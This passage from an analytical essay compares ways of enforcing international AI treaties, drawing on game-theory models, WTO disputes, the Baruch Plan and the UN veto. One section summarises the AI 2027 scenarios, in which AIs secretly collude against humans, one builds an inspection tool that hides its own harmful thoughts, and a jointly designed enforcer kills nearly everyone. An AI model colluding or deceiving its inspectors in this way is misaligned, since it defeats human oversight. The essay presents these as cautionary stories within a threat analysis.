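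Lowering A's expected loss removes its motive to attack, which stronger defences don't do while they are still under construction. If A expected 2.7 points under the enforcer instead of 2, its expected loss would be only 3 points, and a 4-point attack would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. The parties could therefore start the enforcer with mild sanctions and add stronger ones only after it had built a record of fair rulings. The enforcer would deter less until then, and A might still attack if it expected the last stage to be harmful and irreversible.

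### Caps and delays

A cap limits what a system may do without new authority from its government. If each response is 1.2 times the one before, a cap of twice the first sanction stops the growth at the fourth response. The cap has to apply to the total of all sanctions as well as to each response, because a system that responds every five seconds could impose over 17,000 small sanctions in a day.

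A cap on automatic sanctions weakens deterrence against the most tempting breaches. Suppose B's sanction comes one round late, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and B misses one breach in five. B then needs a sanction of 2.8 points to deter a breach that gains 2, and one of 4.2 to deter a breach that gains 3. With a cap of 3, B can deter the first breach but not the second. B's government can reduce this problem by reserving heavier sanctions for ministers to decide. The cap then limits what the machine can do, but A still has to consider what ministers might add.

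Delaying retaliation usually weakens deterrence only slightly. Suppose B detects A's undeclared run after 13 weeks and waits one more before acting. A benefits from the breach for 14 weeks instead of 13, so the sanction has to be about 8 per cent heavier to deter it. The wait slows escalation by limiting B to one response a week, however fast A's system is, and gives B time to collect better evidence.

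B gets this protection even if A refuses to slow down, because the exchange needs responses from both. Expert players reached a similar conclusion about uncrewed aircraft and ships in a wargame by two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense reports that they thought the United States should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China rejected or broke the rules.

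Delaying a response becomes risky when a breach is about to succeed. If A's project will be complete in week 14, B may lose its only chance to stop it if it waits a week. A treaty could let systems act at once in such cases, but only with steps that are easy to reverse, such as temporarily suspending chip keys. States would then have a reason to label too many cases urgent.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each sanction delays it and creates doubt about whether it will come at all. In the earlier example of a cut in chip supplies, the threat deters A as long as A thinks the chance of approval is above one third.

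In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) offer some evidence on the size of this effect. They surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others read that people would. The public was 13 percentage points more likely to expect a launch when the threat was automated. Members of parliament were 9 points more likely to support backing down in that case, though they did not on average find the automated threat more believable.

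Requiring human approval might therefore make a threat somewhat weaker, but most respondents reacted the same way to both versions. The survey concerned a threat that would be extremely harmful to the state carrying it out, which is where automation should help most. Requiring approval probably weakens the threat less when it is a mild sanction that B's government would readily approve. Real governments would also have to be convinced that the automated system existed, whereas respondents were told that it did.

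Human approval protects against errors only if the person can judge the case. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer too much. An official who sees only "93 per cent probability of breach" may approve almost everything. The officers in 1979 could question what their screens showed because they could check other sensors.

A government can also let the machine act and give a person the power to stop it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes this as having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person makes the choice. It discusses the concern that combat may become too fast for either, and gives the example of the Phalanx gun, a warship's last defence against an incoming missile. Unlike missile defence, most sanctions for an undeclared training run could wait for a person's decision, because few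 would lose their value within minutes. On-the-loop supervision would fail in the exchanges where speed is the danger, because the supervisor would have only seconds to intervene.

### The law of countermeasures

International law already has rules that restrain retaliation. A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally violate a state's obligations but is lawful because it responds to another state's violation. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

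The victim must first call on the offender to comply, then give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice if it urgently needs to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, reversible as far as possible, and aimed only at the offender. They must aim to restore compliance, end once the offender complies, and involve no threat or use of force. A state that acts on a mistaken finding is responsible for its own violation, which gives B a legal reason to avoid false alarms.

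B's schedule in the example of the undeclared run only partly fits these rules. Suspending its own declarations would be an ordinary countermeasure after due notice. Cutting off chip supplies might need no special justification if B had never promised to sell chips to A. A cyberattack that damaged the data centre's cooling could count as a use of force, although governments disagree about the threshold. If it did, B's system could not lawfully launch it, even with a minister's approval.

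B loses little by giving notice when the sanction doesn't depend on surprise, as with suspending declarations or chip sales, but notice does give A time to hide evidence and stockpile parts. The requirement that sanctions be commensurate works like a response ratio near 1, so it may not deter a breach from which A gains more than B loses. But the commission's rule also considers the gravity of the violation, so a lawful response need not match B's measurable losses. A's own lawful ratio is zero, because it may not take countermeasures against a lawful countermeasure.

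Of these brakes, the ban on force could weaken deterrence the most, because it rules out most of MAIM's harsher steps. In the earlier model of a breach that might give A lasting dominance, A needed a 0.5 chance of success for the breach to be worthwhile, and severe sanctions raised that threshold to 0.8. If only force could be that severe, B could not deter A without it when A's chance of success lay between those figures. States could restore some deterrence by agreeing in advance to heavy peaceful penalties, such as the loss of a large deposit, since a treaty may replace the general rules on countermeasures with its own, though it cannot authorise aggression.

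## Who gains power under each design

### What a weak state can threaten

The law of countermeasures allows an injured state to respond in proportion, but this helps only a state that has something to withhold. Under a retaliation pact, a state is protected only to the extent that it can harm a state that breaks a promise to it. Automation can make retaliation faster and more certain, but it doesn't increase the harm a state can do. Suppose state A gains 2 points by breaking a promise to state B. A keeps the promise if B can cut its payoff by 6 points, but if B can cut it by only half a point, A comes out 1.5 points ahead by breaking the promise, even if B's system detects the breach at once and always responds.

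Stronger states also lose less from their own mistakes. When A's system wrongly accuses B, B may lose 6 points and can take back only half a point from A. A's government therefore has little reason to pay for accurate monitors or set a high threshold for action, while B has to be nearly certain before it provokes A.

A trade dispute shows how weak a small state's threat can be. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with an online gambling industry, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that American laws shut its companies out of the US market. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could ban remote gambling to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that the ban treated foreign and American horse-race betting firms alike. In 2007 a second panel found the United States had still not complied. The WTO can't itself punish a member. It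 can only permit the injured state to suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender, so at that stage the case resembles a retaliation pact.

Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) put the true loss at no more than $0.5 million a year and described the request as nearly four times the size of Antigua's whole economy. The arbitrators' decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), set the amount at $21 million.

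Antigua then had to find $21 million worth of trade benefits whose loss would hurt the United States. WTO rules required it to look first at recreational services, but the statistics showed no imports of those. Antigua argued that restricting other American services would hardly hurt American firms, while its own consumers would have to find replacements. It therefore got permission to stop protecting American intellectual property, which would let it sell copies of films or software, for example, without paying the owners. Isaac Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, thought this kind of sanction might give small countries more leverage but could be difficult and costly to run.

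The sum was roughly 2 per cent of Antigua's yearly output and about one part in 700,000 of America's. When Antigua sought final authorisation to retaliate in January 2013, it complained that the Americans had "simply failed to respond or do anything" (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013). It had still not retaliated by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2013), and is not known to have done so since. New (2017), in *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*, put the amount owed at some $200 million and the American offer at about $2 million. The larger figure is roughly ten years at $21 million, although the arbitrators had given Antigua a right to retaliate, not a claim to cash. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026).

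Antigua was weak partly because WTO rules don't allow a sanction to exceed the injury. But a higher limit would have helped little, because Antigua never used even the $21 million in sanctions it was allowed.

Antigua was also the only injured party. An undeclared training run may endanger every party to an AI treaty, so a weak state can hope that stronger ones will punish the violator for their own sake. The weak state is more exposed where the treaty promises something to it alone, such as a share of chips or access to advanced models in return for signing, because its own retaliation is the only penalty for breaking that promise.

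### When several states must punish together

Weak states can try to make up for their weakness by retaliating together. Suppose A gains 5 from a breach, and B, C, D and E can each make A lose 2 by losing 1 themselves. At least three must retaliate to make the breach unprofitable, since two would take away only 4 and three would take away 6. A fourth sanction is unnecessary, so each state hopes to *free-ride* by letting the other three retaliate while it avoids the loss of 1.

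If the treaty doesn't name the three states that must impose sanctions, too few may act. Suppose each of the four gains 3 when A gives up the breach. B's sanction makes a difference only if exactly two of the others also impose one. A state that expects no other to act will do nothing, so universal inaction is an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium in which all four behave alike, each acts with a probability of about 84 per cent, and too few act to end the breach about 12 per cent of the time. A rota naming the three states on duty each year would remove this uncertainty, provided those states impose their sanctions.

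If the breach is worth 9 to A, no rota will help, because the other four states together can take away only 8. The state with most to gain from a secret AI project may well be the one furthest ahead, so the pact could fail against the state that the others most want to restrain.

If E controls something that A can't replace, however, it might impose a loss of 10 by itself. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only firm that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A state that controls such a supply could matter more to a pact than a much larger one. The other parties would depend on its willingness to act, and A would know which state to bribe or threaten.

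Automation also lets governments free-ride less openly. E can avoid punishing A without refusing to, by setting its threshold for action at 99 per cent certainty or buying poor sensors, so that its system never has enough evidence to act. The other states can see the threshold if they can read E's code, but they may find it hard to prove that E chose bad sensors on purpose.

#### Retaliation that depends on the others

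Conditional code could reduce free-riding. Suppose B, C, D and E each consider a program that sanctions A after a breach only if the other three states have adopted the same program. E can no longer leave the sanctioning to the others, because if it refuses the program, nobody punishes A and E loses the 3 points it would have gained from stopping the breach.

The programs have to check each other's text, as in Tennenholtz's game, not just each other's moves. Four systems that all follow the rule "sanction if the others do" can satisfy it by all imposing sanctions or by all doing nothing.

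The code helps partly because governments adopt it before a breach. After a breach, each state that punishes is certain to lose 1 point. If there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that the sanctions will be needed, a state that joins beforehand loses an average of only 0.02 points a year. States may agree to that when they would hesitate to give up the full point.

The drawback is that A now has to win over only one of the four to stop all four from retaliating. A program that requires just two other adopters would keep working if one state left, but then E could safely leave and let B, C and D do the punishing. A compromise would be to require all four at first and, if one leaves, let the other three continue for six months, which limits how long any state can free-ride. The condition must also be hard to remove, because E can abstain if it expects B, C and D to rewrite their programs and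 punish A without E.

### Why stronger enforcement makes bargaining harder

States must agree on terms before either design can take effect, and they have more reason to fight over those terms when the pact will bind them firmly. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models this conflict in two stages. First, the states bargain over which of several deals to adopt, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Then they play a repeated game in which either can break the deal.

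A high discount factor helps in the second stage because it gives future retaliation more weight. But it hurts in the first stage, because the longer an agreement will bind, the more a state gains from slightly better terms and the longer it is willing to hold out for them.

The treaty game illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose one version of a treaty gives A 3.5 points a round and B 2.5, and another reverses the figures. Each gets 1 point a round until somebody gives way, and if both give way at once, they split the difference. When the two are equally stubborn, there is an equilibrium in which the talks fail for an average of about three rounds at δ = 0.9 and about 33 at δ = 0.99.

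Code that is hard to change makes the terms last, so, like patience, it raises the stakes of the negotiation. The locks that keep B's government from abandoning a sanction also give A a reason to contest every threshold, response ratio and exemption before it signs. A treaty with a short term would lower the stakes, but it would also weaken the threat of retaliation. Renewal every few years might be a reasonable compromise, although each renewal would reopen the bargaining. The problem is worse with a single enforcer meant to last indefinitely, because states that lose the first negotiation may never get to renegotiate.

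### Points of control over an enforcer

A single enforcer appeals to small states because their protection no longer depends on their own strength. If the enforcer holds a 10-point deposit from every party, state A would forfeit its deposit by breaching the treaty against state B, even if B could do little alone. But the people who build and run the enforcer can make power unequal again.

| Point of control | How a state could misuse it | Possible safeguard |
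|---|---|---|
| Training | Hide an exception for its own projects in the model | Joint training, with testers from every party |
| Hosting | Seize, copy or unplug the computers | Sites in several countries |
| Data | Hold back evidence about itself and its friends | Sensors that belong to the enforcer |
| Thresholds | Ask for a standard of proof that its own secrecy can defeat | Standards that allow for how open each state is |
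| Veto | Block rulings, repairs or appointments | No vote for the accused state |
| Off switch | Stop the enforcer during its own breach | Agreement of several parties |

Spreading the host computers among several countries has a precedent in nuclear planning. The US Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, on which the Baruch Plan drew, proposed distributing dangerous nuclear plants in the same way, so that a state that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no great lead over the others. Computers are easier to distribute than reactors. But an attacker can also copy a model, and one copy may be enough to find out how to deceive the rest.

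Control over data can be a less visible source of power. An enforcer without its own satellites has to rely on states that have them. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied partly on American satellite images when it demanded the special inspections that North Korea refused in 1993. Even if those images were entirely accurate, the United States could choose which countries' sites to show the agency.

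Applying the same standard of proof to every state can still favour secretive ones. Suppose the enforcer acts when it is 90 per cent sure of a breach. State A has a free press and many foreign visitors, so the evidence meets that standard for 80 per cent of its breaches. State C is more secretive, and the evidence meets it for only 40 per cent. If a breach gains 2 points and the sanction is 3, A faces an expected sanction of 2.4 and complies, while C faces one of 1.2 and cheats. Deterring C would take a sanction of more than 5. The enforcer could instead lower the standard of proof for secretive states, but C would call that discrimination.

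If any three of five parties can direct the enforcer, three allies can use it against the other two, so majority rule over the off switch does not make the enforcer neutral.

#### The Baruch Plan

Governments argued over several of these points in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No state could veto the authority's punishments. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

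The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with existing bombs banned and destroyed first and controls introduced afterwards. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Under the American schedule, it would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build more. Most members of the United Nations at the time tended to side with the United States, so Moscow saw an authority that decided by majority as an American instrument. The Americans feared that if they disarmed first, the controls would never come.

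The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians disagree about whether either the United States or the Soviet Union had seriously expected an agreement.

An AI enforcer would raise the same dispute over who must act first. The leading state would want to keep its best models until the enforcer had proved reliable, while the other states would want the leader to give up those models before they let in the meters. Knowledge is hard to surrender in both cases, since a state that deleted a model could still know how to train another.

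#### The veto

The founders of the United Nations had chosen to allow vetoes a year earlier. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force against a state, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block the decision. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement.

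The council has therefore authorised force against Iraq and imposed sanctions on North Korea, but it couldn't act against Russia over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia vetoed even a resolution that deplored the invasion. The veto makes the enforcer useless against the parties that could do the most damage, and lets them protect their friends. It also keeps the great powers in the institution. Without it, they would probably not have joined in 1945, and the council might by now have started a war by trying to coerce one of them.

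A state can sometimes gain a veto that nobody intended. The WTO appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and in September 2026 the United States blocked the process for the 100th time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). The appeal body has been unable to work since 2019, and governments have filed 25 appeals that it cannot hear (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). An AI enforcer could stop working in the same way if every party had to approve each new version of its model. A state that expected an unfavourable ruling could withhold its approval until the old version was too outdated to detect anything.

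### A body that can coerce the strongest

If no party has a veto, the enforcer must be able to impose a loss that even the strongest can't ignore. Weaker parties could withstand that loss even less, so the enforcer could coerce any of them too, whether or not they had breached the treaty.

The states might still resist a single enforcer together. Suppose four states have strengths of 10, 6, 4 and 2, and the enforcer has a strength of 11 and can coerce any state or group weaker than itself. It can overcome each state alone, but the three weaker states have a combined strength of 12, and so do the strongest and the weakest. Several coalitions could therefore stop the enforcer if it abused its power.

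If the leading state pulls ahead to 15, the enforcer needs at least 16, which is more than the other three states have together. Only a coalition that includes the leader can then restrain the enforcer. The further ahead one state is, the more the others have to trust either that state or the enforcer.

This calculation treats power as a single quantity, but a treaty can avoid part of the problem by limiting how the enforcer can punish states. Seizing a deposit hurts only the state that paid it. An enforcer that holds only deposits could rob its members but not conquer them. One that holds digital keys to every party's chips would be far more dangerous. However, an enforcer that can only seize deposits cannot deter a state that is willing to lose its own.

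A strong enforcer is also worth capturing. If state A secretly takes over state B's retaliation system, it gains control of whatever B's government connected to that system. If A secretly takes over the enforcer, it gains leverage over all the parties, and they will mistake A's orders for lawful rulings.

#### Consensus-1

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes a takeover of this kind by the enforcer's makers. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs have goals that their developers never intended, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029, after an arms race, they propose that both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch as the United States and China replace every chip that runs their old models.

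AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an American AI and a Chinese AI design Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty between their countries. Monitors can confirm that the new system is in place, but they can't tell what it will do. Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs, not the two countries, and it inherits the AIs' goals. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. Earlier, the American AI builds a tool for inspecting AI models that is accurate in every test case but wrongly shows that AI's own thoughts to be harmless. Whoever trains an enforcer may also supply the tools for checking it, in which case the other safeguards in the table achieve little.

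AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a different version, in which three AIs, one of them loyal to the United States, design an enforcer called Consensus-1. It enforces a public treaty on AI and a secret agreement that divides outer space among the three AIs. Only top American officials know about the secret agreement. Consensus-1 faithfully enforces both agreements and never turns on humanity. But China's AI has traded away its own government's interests, and the government learns this too late.

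These are stories, so they can't show how likely such a capture is. In both, the AIs can outwit any human inspector. A less capable enforcer could still be captured in a more ordinary way, if one state's engineers built in an advantage for their government.

### Whether a leading state would accept either design

A state far ahead in AI needs a treaty least, but it is the state that others most want to bind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that the United States might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let it get its way in every area and stay on top indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but rivals who feared it might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince these rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if it could.

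The leading state may have a selfish reason to accept an agreement. If racing ahead would bring it 5 points a round, a preventive war would leave it with 0, and an agreement would give it 3, it prefers the agreement once the chance that racing leads to war is above 40 per cent. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree sharply about how likely such a war is.

#### Promises that outlast the balance of power

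A retaliation pact gives rivals little reassurance here because of what Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. A penalty that restrains the United States today may no longer restrain it once it has far more powerful AI. In the treaty game, moving from 3 points to 5 for ever is worth 20 points at δ = 0.9, so the threatened sanctions must take away at least that many points. They must still do so after the United States has pulled ahead, when its rivals' means of punishing it may have become trivial. Rivals also have to consider the *type shift problem*, which is that intentions change. A government that sincerely promised restraint may lose office, or its aims may change once it has overwhelming power.

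A government can't solve this by making a sacrifice to prove its good faith. Suppose the United States gave up 5 points now to reassure its rivals. A restrained government might do that to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would do it too, because it could then safely collect its 20 points. Rivals therefore couldn't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government they face.

Collateral works better, and it makes the country holding it something like a single enforcer. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips can stay abroad indefinitely because the United States keeps using them, whereas a deposit of money returned on a fixed date would only make an aggressive government wait until then.

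The deposit has to be worth more to the United States than what it could gain by overpowering a rival, and a sum that is enormous today may seem small to a country made rich by powerful AI. The paper mentions prized historical artefacts as one kind of collateral that AI would not make more plentiful. The United States might also take the chips back by force, but that would be harder than attacking the rival alone. It would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the first attack.

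#### Automatic limits on the leader

The boldest proposals would limit the United States by technical means. *Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, so the United States could not use them for a first strike. Under *automatic degradation*, a system would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. This amounts to automated retaliation by a state against itself. Punishment would no longer depend on the victim's ability to retaliate, as it did for Antigua. But a false alarm would cripple an innocent United States, and a rival would have a strong incentive to cause one.

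Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to agree today to such a fundamental loss of sovereignty, and they don't think it's obvious that the country should agree.

They also discuss milder steps that the United States could take alone. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave, an idea close to treaty-following AI. It could also give Congress more say over the use of force, though the wording would need care. For example, a 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

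Steps like these would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would dominate it, but Patell and Guest argue that real rivals will be less sure. These rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them.

Suppose China would lose 30 points if it were trampled and 6 if it fought a preventive war. War is then worthwhile only if the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. If China puts the first two probabilities at 50 per cent each and the third at 90 per cent, multiplying them gives a 22.5 per cent chance of being trampled, so it attacks. If modest signs of restraint lower the third probability to 60 per cent, the chance of being trampled falls to 15 per cent, so it waits.

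A retaliation pact would constrain a leading state less than a single enforcer would, because the state would keep its own weapons and could absorb most of the sanctions. The pact would therefore give other states less reassurance. They would be better off with an enforcer that already held the leading state's collateral, but they would have to set this up before that state got too far ahead.

Both designs are easier to agree on while nobody knows who will lead. Suppose the winner of a race gets 5 points a round and the loser 0, while a treaty gives each side 3. A state that thinks it has an even chance of winning expects 2.5 points a round from the race, so it prefers the treaty. It will refuse the treaty if it thinks its chance is above 60 per cent. If the United States and China each put their own chance at 70 per cent, both will refuse, even though at least one of them must be overestimating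 its chance.

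## Central judgement with national sanctions

A leading state that would never let a common body punish it might still accept one that only judges. Enforcement involves four jobs (observing, judging, deciding on a sanction and carrying it out), and existing institutions usually divide them among different actors. At the WTO, panels judge disputes and leave punishment to member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reports its findings to bodies that decide what to do.

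Two proposals for AI also combine the two designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would halt work towards superintelligence. Multi-Sovereign MAIM, which one author proposed on an online forum in 2026, would let both a central body and its member states stop a dangerous project.

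| Arrangement | Who observes | Who judges | Who decides on a sanction | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | The injured state | A panel | The injured state, up to a limit that arbitrators set | The injured state |
| IAEA | Its inspectors | Its Board of Governors | The UN Security Council | Member states |
| MIRI's draft | A technical body and each state's intelligence services | A council of leading states, or a state acting alone | The same council, or a state acting alone | Member states |
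| Multi-Sovereign MAIM | A central body and the states | Both | Both | Both |

### A judge without force

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge with no police could keep merchants honest. Their examples were the "law merchant", the commercial code of medieval Europe, and the fairs of Champagne, where a trader could sell poor goods and leave before the buyer noticed.

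If all merchants knew each other's records, they wouldn't need a judge. They could cheat anyone who had just cheated somebody else, and Milgrom and colleagues prove that this threat keeps patient merchants honest even if no two of them ever meet twice. But if each merchant knows only about his own trades, a cheat's next partner never hears what he did, and everyone cheats. A judge can supply the missing information through a six-step procedure.

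1. Before a trade, each merchant can pay a fee to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who was cheated can appeal to the judge at a further cost, but only if he paid for the enquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and later partners who ask will learn of it.

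Merchants refuse out of self-interest to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. Such a merchant has no reputation left to lose, so he would cheat anyone who trusted him. Self-interest also keeps merchants asking the judge about unpaid judgments, because a merchant who doesn't ask can't appeal if he is cheated, and his partner will therefore cheat him.

The damages must cost the cheat at least as much as he gained, but if they exceed what his good standing is worth to him, he will refuse to pay. They must also cover the victim's cost of appealing.

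The treaty game has the same structure. Each state gets 2 points more per round when both comply than when both breach, and a state that breaches alone gains another 2. Suppose each state loses 0.2 points a round by consulting the judge. At δ = 0.9, good standing is worth 1.8 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 16.2 points, so the judge can order any payment that takes between 2 and 16.2 points from the offender. At δ = 0.5, good standing is worth only 1.8 points, so no payment will work. Milgrom and colleagues give a harder example, in which cheating brings seven times as much as an honest trade, the enquiry takes a third of the honest profit, and half of any damages disappear in the transfer. The system still works there if δ is at least 0.9.

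A treaty would probably gain more from the judge's record than from the damages. In the example of the undeclared training run, A's system wrongly classified B's sanction as a breach, and C's system might have recorded B as the first offender. If all three systems used one register of judgments, A's could classify the sanction as lawful and C's would record the correct first offender. Contrite tit-for-tat failed after false alarms because the two sides' records disagreed, and the register would give it the common record it needs.

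The boycott may be harder to copy, because a merchant who deals with a known cheat loses by it, while a state that sells chips to a convicted state gets paid. C therefore has a reason to ignore the ruling, and the treaty would have to make such sales themselves a breach.

### When the judge is wrong or corrupt

In the model, the judge never makes a mistake. If he did, an innocent state would usually still pay damages, since it would lose more by giving up its good standing. Suppose damages are 4 points and the judge sometimes convicts A wrongly. With the figures above, A keeps paying as long as this happens in fewer than about one round in three. A therefore loses some points from a wrong ruling, but the ruling doesn't start a cycle of retaliation.

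By the same arithmetic, the more a state gains from the treaty, the more unfair rulings it will accept before it leaves. This limits how biased a judge can be, and it gives a judge who wants to keep every state in the treaty a reason to favour those that gain least from it.

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest merchant pays a bribe. They find an equilibrium in which the merchant refuses because he expects that if he pays once, the judge will demand more every time. He also skips the enquiry for that round, so the judge loses his fee. They expect more trouble from guilty merchants, who can offer the judge a share of their next fraud if he hides their unpaid judgments.

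An AI judge may have no fee to lose, so the states could instead make its register visible to all of them, which would prevent the judge from showing B and C different records. That would expose a false entry against A, or the removal of a true one, but not a breach that the judge never recorded.

The history behind the model is in dispute. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs, not private judges who relied on reputation. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled entry and could jail cheats caught there. So although the model shows that a judge without force could keep order, the fairs are poor evidence that this happened in practice.

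Milgrom and colleagues also explain why states later took over enforcement. A state can seize a cheat's property, so merchants no longer have to pay to check on each other before every trade. A single enforcer that held deposits would save treaty parties the same expense.

### Telling the states that were not hurt

A common body can be useful even if it awards no damages. Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, modelled one that only confirms and announces breaches, so that countries other than the victim can also punish the offender. Each of the three countries in the model has one trading partner that is stronger than it in their shared trade and one that is weaker.

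If power is equal in every pair, publicity doesn't help in his basic model. A country that expects both partners to punish it has no reason to cheat only one of them. It cheats both at once, which doubles both its gain and its loss. Publicity helps when power is unequal, because a third country can supply the punishment that a weak victim can't. Payments between countries could offset only part of the imbalance, because a country can also break its promise to pay.

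Maggi concludes that outsiders need to punish a breach only when the strong cheat the weak, and then only enough to make up for what the victim can't take back itself. In the earlier example, A gains 2 points by breaking a promise and B can take back only half a point, so the others need to take away 1.5 more between them. Punishment beyond that adds no deterrence, and if monitoring is slightly unreliable, it makes each false alarm more harmful.

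Joint punishment can also keep the punished state from turning to other trading partners. If only B stops buying A's goods, A can sell more to C, so A loses less than half of what it would lose if both stopped buying. Likewise, a state that can no longer buy chips from B can look for another supplier.

An accused state might try to keep the investigators out. Maggi shows that this needn't weaken enforcement if the central body can announce the obstruction and the other states punish it like a breach. His result depends on two conditions that an AI treaty may not meet. First, the obstruction has to be visible, but a government can quietly leave documents out of a file. Second, the government must have no reason to obstruct except to hide a breach, but many states would keep inspectors away from their data centres just to protect secrets.

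The strongest country may have little interest in such a system. In an extension of the model, one country leads but others may overtake it. Countries gain more from enforcing one another's agreements when the lead changes hands often, because the current leader may later need help. A state that expects AI to keep it ahead permanently gains little from protecting weaker states.

Evidence from trade is thin. Maggi notes that up to 1999 the members of the world trade system had never openly punished an offender together. He thinks an unspoken threat of joint punishment may explain why strong countries hadn't blatantly and repeatedly broken the main rules at weak countries' expense, but he calls his evidence anecdotal.

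### Panels and permissions at the WTO

A WTO case starts when a state that considers itself injured files a complaint. If talks fail, a panel of experts rules on the complaint, and either side can appeal. A losing state gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to suspend some of its own obligations, and arbitrators limit the amount to the harm it suffered. Before 1995 any member, including the loser, could block a ruling. Since then a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

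These rules deal with several dangers of a retaliation pact. A state has to convince a panel before it retaliates, so a mistake by its own officials shouldn't lead to a sanction. The limit keeps the response ratio at or below 1, and the loser may not retaliate against an authorised sanction. If the panel is wrong, the loser can appeal. But the WTO can't make a powerful loser comply, and its permission to retaliate is of little use to a winner as weak as Antigua.

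Cases are also slow, often taking several years. The remedy normally doesn't cover past harm, so the offender keeps what it gained in the meantime. A trade agreement can survive this because the victim will still be there to retaliate. At δ = 0.9 a year, the treaty game can withstand a lag of six years. But a ruling on a secret AI project that might succeed within a year would come too late.

The United States has paralysed the WTO's Appellate Body since 2019 by blocking appointments to it. It says the body exceeded its powers by inventing obligations that members never accepted, so the judge's alleged bias is part of the dispute. Panels still issue rulings, but a losing state can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which can't hear the case. Until the appeal is heard, the ruling has no legal effect and the winner can't get permission to retaliate, so the loser has in practice regained the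 veto it gave up in 1995.

In March 2018, for example, the United States announced tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, citing national security. China imposed duties on American goods in April without waiting for a ruling. It argued that the tariffs were really a kind of trade protection to which the rules allow a quick response. A WTO panel ruled against the American tariffs in December 2022, and another ruled against the Chinese duties in August 2023. Both states appealed, so neither ruling took effect. Each went on treating the other as the offender, as two systems in a retaliation pact would after a disputed alarm.

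Other members have tried to repair the system in two ways. In 2020 the European Union, China and others agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, which restores a common judge for the members that take part. In 2021 the EU also changed its law so that it can retaliate when an opponent blocks a case with an appeal that nobody can hear. The change restores the threat of retaliation but gives up some of the common control over it.

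An AI treaty could avoid this failure by letting a first ruling stand if no appeal takes place within a fixed time. States might then object to being bound by a judge nobody can correct.

### Who inspects, and who acts on the report

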